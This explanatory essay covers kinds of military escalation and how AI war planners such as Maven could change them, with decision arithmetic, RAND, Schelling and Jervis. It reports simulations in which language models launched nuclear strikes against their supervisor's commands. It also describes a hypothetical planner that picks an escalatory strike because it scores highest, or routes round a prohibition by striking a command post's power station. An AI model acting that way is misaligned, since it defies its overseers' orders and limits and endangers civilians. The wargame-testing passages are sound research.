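# Chosen, Inadvertent and Accidental Escalation, and How AI War Planners Could Change Each

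## What escalation is and the different ways it comes about

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side regards as significant. Strategists call such a line a threshold, and examples include the first attack on a country's homeland and the first use of a nuclear weapon. This definition of escalation comes almost word for word from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote it for the US Air Force after several war games had escalated in ways that surprised even the people running them. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Army, keeps the 2008 definition unchanged.

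Whether a conflict has escalated depends on how the parties interpret the violence, not on how much destruction it causes. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping in the Second World War grew from almost nothing to the ruin of Japan's economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the war. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima did, because leaders on both sides saw it as the start of something new, even though the first firebombing of Tokyo, five months earlier, had killed more people.

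Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, treats thresholds as existing only in the minds of the parties. Both sides may see the same threshold, as with a recognised border. But a threshold can also matter greatly to one side and go unnoticed by the other, which may then cross it without knowing. In 1995 NATO was bombing the Bosnian Serb army and wanted to extend its attacks to north-west Bosnia, where air defences were dense. Its planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles, which they had not yet used in that campaign, because the missiles were available and suited the job. Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation, although nobody at NATO had decided to escalate.

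Better intelligence would help with this only up to a point, because a government may not know its own threshold until somebody crosses it. Morgan and colleagues doubted that American leaders could say in advance how they would respond to the destruction of US satellites. Even in hindsight, people can misidentify a threshold. Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War in 1950 because United Nations troops were nearing the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Chinese records later suggested that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, which those troops had crossed well before they neared the Yalu.

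### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental

The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs in 1965. Morgan and colleagues object that "you cannot fall up a ladder." Climbing takes effort and intent, they argue, but much escalation happens without either. They divide escalation into three kinds according to how it comes about.

In deliberate escalation, the kind that fits the ladder, an actor knows that a step will or may cross a threshold and takes it anyway. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy. In inadvertent escalation, the actor acts intentionally but does not expect to cross the other side's threshold. The Bosnian Tomahawks are an example, and the political scientist Barry Posen described how conventional operations could cause it by threatening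 an enemy's nuclear forces. Accidental escalation comes from an act that the leadership did not intend, such as a malfunction, a raid on the wrong target, or an attack by a unit that misunderstood or ignored its orders.

The division helps show where threats of punishment can work. *Back to the Brink* (Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten, 2016), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, uses the same three mechanisms and points out that such threats are of little help against inadvertent or accidental escalation. A threat can influence someone who is deciding whether to cross a line, but not a navigator with a bad map or a planner who doesn't know the line exists.

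RAND separates two main motives for deliberate escalation. Instrumental escalation aims to improve the escalator's position directly, for example by raising its chance of winning. In "suggestive" escalation, the actor crosses one threshold as a signal, to make the opponent fear the next. The standard example is Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965, in which planners moved the attacks gradually closer to Hanoi so that its leaders would expect worse. Mazarr and colleagues keep the distinction and observe that states sometimes take steps precisely because they are escalatory.

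The distinction is real, but some cases blur it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility both to set the programme back and to show that it would go on obstructing it. RAND counts Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991 as instrumental, although the effect Iraq wanted was political. RAND also allows for rarer motives, including damage for its own sake. Because a signal is also a means to an end, there is a case for defining instrumental escalation more broadly, as any step that an actor knows to be escalatory and chooses because it expects the step to serve an objective. The broader definition suits the question about AI better, since a system built to pursue an objective could choose a damaging strike or a threatening one for the same reason.

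### Two questions that sort the cases

Two questions do most of the sorting. Did the responsible leadership intend the act? And did it expect to cross a threshold?

| Leadership intended the act? | Leadership expected to cross a threshold? | Kind of escalation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deliberate | Germany begins unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple Britain's war economy |
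| Yes | No | Inadvertent | NATO fires cruise missiles at Bosnian Serb air defences because they suit the target |
| No | No | Accidental | German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940 |
| No | Yes, as a risk | Accidental act, deliberate risk | Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis accept that forces may clash without orders (the feared war did not come) |

The last row describes brinkmanship, in which a leader deliberately creates a shared danger that events will run out of control and hopes the opponent backs down first. RAND's scheme has no separate category for brinkmanship and puts it under suggestive escalation. That category fits the leader's decision to run the risk, but if a clash follows, nobody will have ordered it.

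Whether an escalation is classed as deliberate or accidental can depend on whose intention counts. Late in the Vietnam War, the American general John Lavelle let his aircrews attack missile sites in North Vietnam before the sites had fired, against the rules of engagement, and told the crews to report that the sites had fired first. Lavelle intended the strikes, but his superiors apparently did not, so textbooks described the case as accidental escalation by a commander exceeding his orders. As Morgan recounts, a review later found that Lavelle's conduct had been consistent with secret orders from President Nixon. If so, the strikes were deliberate escalation, and they were misclassified because the record of who had ordered them was incomplete.

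Expectation is also a matter of degree. Leaders sometimes recognize that a step might be escalatory but misjudge the danger so badly that the result looks more inadvertent than deliberate. A single crisis can also include several of the types of escalation in the table. In August 1940, for example, German aircraft bombed London by accident, and Britain chose to bomb Berlin the following night.

### Why misperception has no row of its own

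Misperception is a false belief about the other side's intentions, capabilities or likely response. The political scientist Robert Jervis made it central to the study of how states get into conflicts. It is a cause that can lead to more than one of the outcomes in the table, so the table does not list it as a fourth kind of escalation.

Inadvertent escalation nearly always involves a mistaken belief, since the actor misjudges the other side's threshold, and deliberate escalation often does too. In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin wrongly believed they were under North Vietnamese attack and defended themselves for hours. The United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities. RAND lists the episode as an accident, but by the two questions it looks deliberate. Washington acted on a false belief, but it intended the air strikes and nobody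 there could have thought they were routine.

An accident can happen without any misperception, but it can easily lead to one. Mazarr and colleagues note that a state affected by an inadvertent step will more likely than not presume that the other side meant it, especially in a war or an intense crisis. If a state presumes the same about a stray bomb, it may see grounds to retaliate.

### AI planners in 2026

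An AI planner is an AI system that proposes, ranks or selects military courses of action to achieve a stated objective, with or without human approval. A course of action is a candidate plan that specifies which forces do what, where and in what order.

The most prominent system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. It shows data from many intelligence sources on one screen and uses AI tools to analyse it. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the tools spot and classify objects, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. They also create, test and prioritise courses of action, so Maven covers planning as well as targeting.

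Such tools were used on a new scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by a serving Air Force officer, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) notes that NATO announced in August that its own Maven system was fully operational.

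Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Maven's place in the American targeting process. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, from which the operations staff write orders for the air crews. Maven speeds up at least some of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said in March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop.

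How much the AI contributes to those decisions is harder to establish. Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military ran inside Maven. Defense One describes it as an interface that helps to synchronise other modules and does not itself recommend targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026) reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign unclear, which seems the safest reading.

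One strike from that first day shows how little human approval can guarantee. An American missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other counts are higher. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The Decoder reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, and later reviews of the site never corrected the entry. Defense One concludes that targeting moved too fast for the checks to keep up, while RUSI blames faulty data and calls the error human. Both explanations can be true, since slower staff with the same database might also have hit the school, but the tempo may have removed the chance for somebody to look again. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

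Evidence on the drafting of whole plans is thinner. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system tasked with building courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises planning agents from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The 36% figure comes from the company's own marketing. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on another tool. All three accounts describe systems that generate options, and none describes a machine deciding whether to widen a war.

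The options commanders are given still shape their decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. O'Connor also cites press reports in which officials said that by July Cooper was warning Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A commander who keeps asking for targets at that point may have to look in categories that planners had previously left alone, and attacks on targets once off limits are among RAND's standard examples of escalation.

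Officially, all of this is advice, because the system proposes or ranks options and a person with authority chooses. In delegated choice, the system's selection takes effect without a separate human decision. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could push warfare beyond the speed of human thought. That is a forecast, and current American policy points away from delegation. Still, the line between advice and delegated choice is not sharp. Feldstein describes the time that operators have to review a target as exceedingly small, and a person who spends a few seconds on each item and approves whatever is at the top of the list still has the authority to choose but exercises little judgment.

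When the planner only advises, the two questions are still about people, even if the planner supplied the belief about where the enemy's threshold lies. When the choice is delegated, leaders set an objective and some limits, and the system selects the act. Suppose the system forecasts that a strike will probably cross the enemy's threshold, but selects it anyway because that plan scores highest. The leaders neither intended the strike nor expected the crossing, so the escalation counts as accidental in the table. Yet the system followed the logic of instrumental escalation, and a check for malfunctions or unauthorised fire would not catch the strike, because nothing broke and nobody exceeded an order.

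## Escalation chosen because it serves an objective

A leader who deliberately escalates a war has usually weighed what the step might gain against the harm it might bring on their own side. Few leaders write this calculation down, but an AI planner that ranks courses of action by score performs some version of it every time, so the terms are worth defining.

Mazarr and colleagues give the logic in words: a state with the means to escalate has an incentive to do so unless it already expects to win, or unless the added costs outweigh the expected benefit. In symbols, an actor escalates when

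(p₁ − p₀) · V > r · C

Here p₀ is the chance of success if the actor holds back, and p₁ is the chance if it takes the step. V is the value of succeeding. The step adds a risk, r, of a response that harms the actor, and C is the size of that harm in the same units as V.

Suppose a step would raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, the aim is worth 100, and there is a 5 per cent risk of a response that would inflict a loss of 1,000. The expected gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the actor holds back. If the aim is worth 200 instead, the expected gain doubles to 60 and the actor escalates.

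Nothing else differs between the two cases. The actor has the odds right, knows that the step crosses a threshold and knows what might follow. Better intelligence might prevent the same act if it came from a wrong estimate of r, but here it would only confirm the decision. Anyone who thinks the step was wrong has to argue about how much the aim is worth (the break-even value is about 167) or about what counts as a loss.

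The formula leaves out the direct drawbacks of the step itself, which a fuller version would subtract from the gain. RAND counts these drawbacks, including casualties, hostile opinion abroad, damage to postwar relations and moral qualms, as one of two general restraints on escalation. The other is the risk of setting off a chain of further escalation. Herman Kahn thought this second restraint mattered more. In a passage from *On Escalation* reprinted by the Hudson Institute, he argues that fear of the other side's reaction, or overreaction, deters escalation most often.

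Planners should not expect to know these numbers in a real crisis. Mazarr and colleagues warn that escalatory risk depends on perception and cannot be reduced to a single figure, and Kahn conceded that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong." The difficulty is worst where the stakes are highest. If the feared response is a nuclear war that counts as a loss of 100,000 on this scale, the first case depends on whether r is above or below three in ten thousand. No record of past crises could settle that, so any such figure displayed by a planning tool is a guess.

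### How the wording of an aim changes the sum

An objective can lead an actor to escalate without making the actor's aim more important. In the last two rows below, the aim is still worth 100.

| Change to the first case | Gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | Holds back |
| The aim is worth 200 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | Escalates |
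| A deadline cuts p₀ from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | Escalates |
| The objective counts only 400 of the 1,000 in costs | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Escalates |

Blockades and negotiations are slow, so an actor that must succeed by the end of the month loses most of its chance of succeeding through them. The fast, violent option then looks better by comparison, although it hasn't improved. Sometimes the deadline is real, and RAND's examples of instrumental escalation include an attack to rescue hostages whom further talks seem unlikely to free. But a deadline can also be set for administrative convenience, and a planner that treats a briefing date as a condition of success will favour escalation in order to meet it.

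An open-ended objective can justify repeated strikes, and the risk of a costly response accumulates with each one. "Reopen the strait to shipping" is an objective that can be completed. Once ships are passing safely, p₀ is close to 1 and another strike gains almost nothing. "Degrade the enemy's forces as far as possible" sets no point at which the strikes have achieved their aim. Suppose each new round of strikes is worth 60 and carries the same 5 per cent risk of a response that causes a loss of 1,000. Every round passes the test, because the gain of 60 exceeds the expected loss of 50, yet over ten independent rounds the chance of at least one such response is about 40 per cent.

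An unlimited aim may also raise r, because an enemy that sees no settlement it could live with has less reason to hold back. Mazarr and colleagues list 15 questions for judging how escalatory a proposed action is, including whether it signals more absolute or expansive war aims. Aims tend to become less limited during a war anyway. RAND observes that as losses mount, victory seems more imperative and the risks of a once-forbidding step begin to seem small by comparison.

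The result in the last row of the table can occur without a forecasting error. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 would fall on civilians and allied countries, and the planner's objective counts only losses to its own forces. The planner could predict all the damage accurately and still rank the strike first, because its score leaves out most of it.

A planner scored on the outcome of one war would also leave out harm that comes after it. Kahn expected that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the barrier to using them again, and he doubted that a custom could be restored once broken. He therefore thought it shortsighted for the United States to cross the nuclear threshold for tactical convenience.

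### Kahn's ladder and escalation dominance

The value of p₁ depends on the opponent's next move. In Kahn's typical case, either side could win by increasing its effort if the other side did not match the increase. If the opponent matches it and p₁ is 0.45 instead of 0.7, even an aim worth 200 yields a gain of only 10.

Kahn meant his 44-rung ladder to help strategists think about such exchanges. It listed the options open to two sides in a confrontation, from a minor crisis to all-out war. He stressed that there were many paths between these extremes and that none was inevitable. More than half of the rungs involved some use of nuclear weapons.

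Kahn also used the ladder to describe superiority. War on the Rocks quotes his definition of escalation dominance, which a side has when it enjoys "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder." RAND describes the same condition from the point of view of the weaker side, which can find no step that would improve its position. Dominance makes p₁ high and r low, so it should make threats of escalation persuasive, as long as the enemy recognises it.

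Escalation dominance is rarely complete. Even a much weaker enemy may turn to irregular warfare or use its own citizens as human shields. Strength on one part of the escalation ladder, or in one part of the world, also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration suggested answering a Soviet attack on Western Europe by striking Soviet interests where American forces were clearly stronger, such as Cuba or the Far East. RAND recounts that the idea failed because Moscow might have accepted those losses in exchange for victory in Europe. The strikes could have succeeded and still left p₁ about the same as p₀.

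An AI planner that simulates only the next exchange could easily overrate escalation dominance, because it would count its own side's advantage but miss that the enemy could shift the conflict elsewhere. By the 1980s, Kahn held that the United States would have escalation dominance only if Soviet leaders always preferred conciliation to continued conflict, and that this required far larger forces than those needed to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation.

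### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

When two states can each destroy the other, a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that a threat generally has to be certain. Someone who says only that they *may* retaliate admits that they still have a choice, and the opponent can guess that they will choose not to. The exception is a threat whose fulfilment is partly outside the threatener's control.

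Schelling's purest example is a little black box that contains a roulette wheel and a device that will provoke total war. The owner sets it going and tells the Russians the odds that a spin will trigger the device. The wheel spins once a day until they comply, and the owner can do nothing to stop it. The owner never has to decide on war, so the Russians cannot dismiss the threat as one that nobody would carry out.

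Real crises offer rougher versions of the box. Schelling discusses the option of sending an armoured column to Berlin if the Soviet Union cut off land access. The column might achieve little by fighting, but its presence would create a risk of a larger war that neither side wanted or could be sure of preventing.

Schelling's example of a 1 per cent risk of war per week shows how the pressure builds. Suppose the opponent would lose 100 by giving in and 1,000 in a war. Holding out for five weeks carries a risk of just under 5 per cent, so the expected loss is about 49, less than the loss from giving in. Over eleven weeks the risk is about 10.5 per cent, and the expected loss is more than 100. The opponent's choice therefore depends on how long it expects the other side to hold out, and the other side faces the same question. A week without war doesn't show that there was no danger, and Schelling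 compares it to surviving one turn of Russian roulette.

Schelling pictures the brink in brinkmanship as a steepening slope, on which a person may slip while trying hard not to. He rejects the image of a cliff edge because someone standing there could still decide whether to jump.

Brinkmanship therefore mixes choice with accident. The leader chooses the risk, but a collision, a false alarm or a local commander's panic may start the war. In ordinary escalation a leader accepts r for a better chance of success, whereas a leader practising brinkmanship raises r because the danger itself may sway the opponent. Schelling remarks that too much safety may weaken the threat, so a government that relies on the danger has a reason to leave some of it in place, which complicates the usual remedies for accidents.

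In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) object that this account "discounts humans". During the Cuban missile crisis, one American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and another was shot down over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event started a war by itself, because leaders could still decide how to respond. Pauly and McDermott therefore argue that much of the chance lies in how leaders decide, since they may lose their temper or misjudge the other side's motives. Chance also comes from accidents and from subordinates whom leaders cannot control.

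They are right that an accident seldom leads to war without a further choice. But Schelling did give people some role. His list of ways a war might start inadvertently includes "panic, madness, or mischief", and he spends several pages on why even calm governments decide unpredictably in a crisis. The disagreement matters in practice because, if leaders still have a choice after an accident, time to think and a working communication line to the other capital can still stop the escalation.

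Delegating the choice of response to an AI planner could remove that pause. A government might also be tempted to use the planner as a version of the black box, because an opponent could not count on the government to reconsider if the system answers attacks without further orders. Schelling allows that a more automatic mechanism may be less risky, because the opponent has less incentive to test the owner's nerve. But his box depends on the opponent knowing the odds and having seen that the mechanism is real. A rival that cannot inspect the software has neither assurance, and even the owner may not know the odds.

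### Limits, penalties and prohibitions

When an actor with sound beliefs chooses to escalate, a safeguard has to change the objective or limit the authority to pursue it. The simplest safeguard is to state what the force is for, what it may not do and when it should stop. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam, it placed many restrictions on the campaign, chiefly to avoid provoking Chinese or Soviet intervention. In effect, American leaders accounted for r · C in the orders so that aircrews did not have to estimate it.

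Mounting losses can lead the people who set such limits to drop them. An end condition such as "until the enemy stops firing" lets the enemy decide how long the campaign lasts. RAND also warns that visible restraint may encourage an adversary to escalate by signalling a reluctance to fight at higher levels of violence.

Designers can set limits on an AI planner as penalties or as prohibitions. A penalty subtracts points from any plan that crosses a listed threshold. In the case where the aim is worth 200, the gain from escalating is 60 and the expected loss is 50. A penalty of 20 raises the loss to 70, so the planner does not escalate. But if the aim is worth 300, the gain is 90 and the planner escalates despite the penalty. Designers have to choose the size of the penalty before they know how high the stakes will be.

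A prohibition removes the option whatever the stakes. It works best where the line is clear, and Kahn thought that once a war had begun, the clearest line was between using and not using nuclear weapons. A rule against attacking the enemy's command system is much harder to apply. For example, a planner barred from striking a command post might instead select the power station that supplies it.

A prohibition can also fail to stop gradual escalation. Mazarr and colleagues cite General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards the Yalu River in 1950 as a series of moves that together amounted to an escalation, though some or all of them might have looked insignificant alone. A rule applied to one strike at a time can miss this kind of escalation. The remedy would be to test the whole campaign against the limit, but somebody would first have to define the limit for a campaign.

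Telling a system not to do something does not make it unable to do it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 language models in simulated settings. Models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not remove the risk. In a real force, important prohibitions would have to be enforced through the permissions of the surrounding system, so that a forbidden order could not go out even if the model produced one.

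### Instructions that reduced escalation in a wargame

Written instructions do have some effect, and they take almost no effort to add. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested how much difference a few sentences could make. It adapted a wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which a single language model plays eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation has its own history and objectives and picks from 27 actions, whose scores range from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack.

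Elbaum and Panter used the neutral starting scenario, with no invasion or cyberattack under way. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard test because they expected it to escalate readily. They ran each version of the game ten times.

One set of runs varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The other kept the temperature at 1.0 and added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on escalation, for example that adversaries may misread actions. Another was an instruction to write private notes on balancing the model's objectives against the chance of unwanted responses, and the third was an instruction to write private notes on de-escalation strategies.

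| Setting or added instruction | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Notes on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation notes cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent. They also reduced nuclear actions to zero, from an average of 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across all ten original games. Some escalation remained, with an average score on the last day of 6.5 with the notes, compared with 11.1 without them.

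Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that a model's behaviour in a wargame like theirs depends heavily on the setup, so a game run with careless instructions may overstate the danger. They tested one small model and acknowledge that the game had no measure of whether the nations achieved their objectives.

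Without that measure, a low score could mean that a nation found a way to achieve its aim with less escalation, or that it gave up on the aim. Only the first would reassure a commander, and a commander who suspected the second might delete the instruction as soon as the war went badly. The game also provides little evidence about cases like the one in which the aim is worth 200, where the instruction must restrain a planner that has a strong reason to escalate.

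The temperature result also may not generalize to other models. A low temperature makes a model stick to its most probable answers. In this game those answers were milder than the improbable ones, but a model whose most probable answer was a strike would recommend the strike more consistently. Elbaum and Panter note that Jensen and colleagues, in a separate comparison of seven models at a temperature of zero, still found that some escalated far more than others.

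The summary of research had the smallest effect of the three additions. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one small model and a 50-word summary, but it fits the decision rule because an actor can know how escalation works and still have an objective that favours it.

### Human approval

Many proposals for military AI rely on a person to catch what was left out of the system's objective. In the strictest version, the system must stop at named thresholds, such as the first strike on an enemy's homeland, until a person with the right authority approves the step.

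A person's approval is not a safeguard if they do not see that the plan escalates. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, ordered the army to mobilise while he was still trying to keep Britain out of the war. The army's plan required troops to cross into Belgium and seize the rail junction at Liège, which would trigger Britain's treaty commitment to defend Belgium. According to RAND, nobody outside the German army could have explained to him that mobilising meant marching into Belgium. Although he headed the government, his approval was a weak check because the decisive detail was in a plan that other people had written.

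An AI planner could reproduce that situation many times a day. It may combine hundreds of actions in one plan, and the person approving it may see only a summary and a score. The planner can flag only thresholds that somebody has listed. The Bosnian Serb reaction to Tomahawk missiles in 1995 showed that an ordinary choice of weapon can cross an unlisted threshold.

A better request for approval would state which threshold the plan might cross, in whose view, and which milder option ranked second. The questions in Mazarr and colleagues' framework could supply some of the triggers, such as whether an option threatens the rival's political leadership, could look like part of a disarming strike, or goes well beyond a response in kind. Mazarr and colleagues do not promise that these questions will reveal every danger, and someone still needs time to answer them.

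Even a well-informed approver may say yes, because someone who shares the planner's objective and values it equally will also reach 60 against 50. Approval adds protection when the approver weighs costs that the planner leaves out, which is an argument for giving the decision to someone responsible for more than the campaign. Schelling makes the related point that a person acting on delegated authority won't necessarily decide as a president or cabinet would have.

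### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Governments have made their strongest promises of human control over nuclear weapons, where a response could do the most harm. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress declared as US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out such a decision.

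These are statements of national policy and a shared affirmation by two leaders. None is a treaty or provides for inspection, and Russia is not a party to any of them. Other arms control has also weakened. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Verification would be difficult even with a treaty. Under an earlier agreement, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no equivalent test exists for AI. An inspector might confirm that a launch procedure requires a person, but would have much more trouble determining how far software had shaped the options presented to that person.

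The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command networks, known as JADC2, uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information for commanders, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president could keep sole authority over a launch and still depend on that analysis to understand the attack and choose a response. The 2022 wording covers some of this because it includes actions critical to "informing" the decision, but it does not define which actions are critical. These pledges also do not require human approval for a conventional strike selected by AI, even one that leads the other side to consider using nuclear weapons.

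## How misreading the other side produces escalation

Limits, penalties and approval rules can restrain an actor that sees the situation correctly but has a dangerous objective, but they do much less when the actor misreads the enemy. A commander who wrongly believes an attack is coming may strike first for purely defensive reasons, and a superior who shares the belief will approve.

Robert Jervis explained how such beliefs arise in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* and in several articles. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) also counts misjudging consequences as misperception, and *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) includes errors about third countries as well as enemies. Leaders can also misread the situation another state is in. Jervis observes that when a state does something unwelcome, others usually conclude that they misjudged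 its motives, but they may instead have missed the pressures it was under.

### The spiral model

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whether or not Britain wanted to.

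The spiral model describes what happens when states don't notice this effect:

1. A state that wants only to keep what it has builds up its forces, because no higher authority will protect it.
2. A neighbour with equally modest aims sees forces that could attack it, and arms in response.
3. The first state assumes that its own peaceful aims are obvious. It can think of no innocent reason for the neighbour's response, so it concludes that the neighbour is aggressive.
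4. It arms further, and the neighbour goes through the same reasoning about it.

The third step causes most of the harm because one side now takes the other's fear as evidence of guilt. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, only an aggressor had any reason to object to the treaty, so a Soviet objection could not come from fear.

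### The deterrence model

In the deterrence model, an aggressor makes the opposite mistake. It underestimates how willing other states are to fight, and goes further than it otherwise would. Those states may encourage the error by offering compromises, which the aggressor takes as weakness. In the summer of 1939, for example, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight.

Suppose a state reinforces a border garrison and its neighbour then moves three brigades forward. Under the spiral model, the neighbour is acting out of fear, and the state should reassure it. Under the deterrence model, the neighbour is testing the state's resolve, and reassurance is the worst response.

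| What the neighbour wants | If the state responds firmly | If the state conciliates |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The neighbour sees its fears confirmed and arms further | Tension can fall |
| Territory | The neighbour may hold back | The neighbour may read weakness and press on |

According to a teaching handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, sometimes both approaches work and sometimes neither does, but often one works while the other makes matters worse. A more accurate count of brigades won't show which of these cases applies. Jervis thought that supporters of the two models, in their long quarrel, disagreed mostly about what a particular adversary wanted and much less about theory.

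This matters for an AI planner because somebody has to describe the adversary to it. If that person writes in its instructions that the neighbour is expansionist, they have already chosen the bottom row. The planner will recommend firmness, the neighbour will react, and the planner may then cite the reaction as confirmation that the neighbour is expansionist.

### Signals and indices

In an earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis divided the evidence that states have about each other into signals and indices. A signal, such as an ultimatum or a promise not to invade, gets its meaning from a shared understanding, so a liar can send the same signal as an honest government. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to a state's capabilities or intentions and is therefore harder to fake, such as keeping fuel and field hospitals away from the border.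 Indices can still mislead, because a government that knows what its enemy watches can stage it.

Even an honest signal can fail if the other side overlooks it. Shortly before the Spanish-American War, President William McKinley gave a speech that he thought strongly warned Spain to make major concessions over Cuba or face American intervention. Jervis recounts that Spanish leaders, who were chiefly worried about American aid to the Cuban rebels, searched the speech for that subject and passed quickly over the paragraphs McKinley considered vital. Senders also make the mistake of assuming that their message has been understood. The Soviet missiles in Cuba surprised the United States in 1962 partly because Washington believed Moscow already understood that they were unacceptable.

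### Why the errors tend to run towards hostility

Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders want to think well of their own decisions, so they find it hard to see those decisions as threats to others. Dramatic events, such as a new weapon or the occupation of a province, also get more attention than quiet ones. For example, American leaders drew few conclusions from the Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War or from Moscow's agreement to the Austrian State Treaty of 1955.

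Jervis's 1976 book also describes a tendency to see other governments as more unified and purposeful than they are. Officials know how muddled their own ministries are, but they see only what foreign ministries do and read a plan into it. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 got lost and strayed into Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Soviet side could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

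More automation could strengthen this tendency. If a rival's software moves a squadron because a sensor reading changed, it may look as if leaders in the capital ordered the move. An analyst who asks a language model what the rival intends by the move has already assumed that the rival intended something.

### When a war can be blamed on misperception

Jervis was more cautious about blaming war on misperception than some summaries of his work suggest. He rejected the argument that because somebody loses every war, every war must involve a serious misperception. A state can choose to fight knowing it might lose if the alternative looks worse. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan's leaders still thought the war was worth the risk, and Japan won.

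False beliefs are easy to find in the archives, so he also asked whether correct ones would have kept the peace. He thought they would not have prevented the Second World War in Europe. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier, and if Hitler had understood them, he might have fought more cleverly. He found the First World War harder to judge. He suspected that the misreadings of intentions in July 1914 were not crucial, because Germany would probably have gone to war even knowing that it would face Britain, France and Russia together. But all the participants expected a short war. He thought they might well have held back if they had known it would last four years, so that "in at least one sense" misperception caused it.

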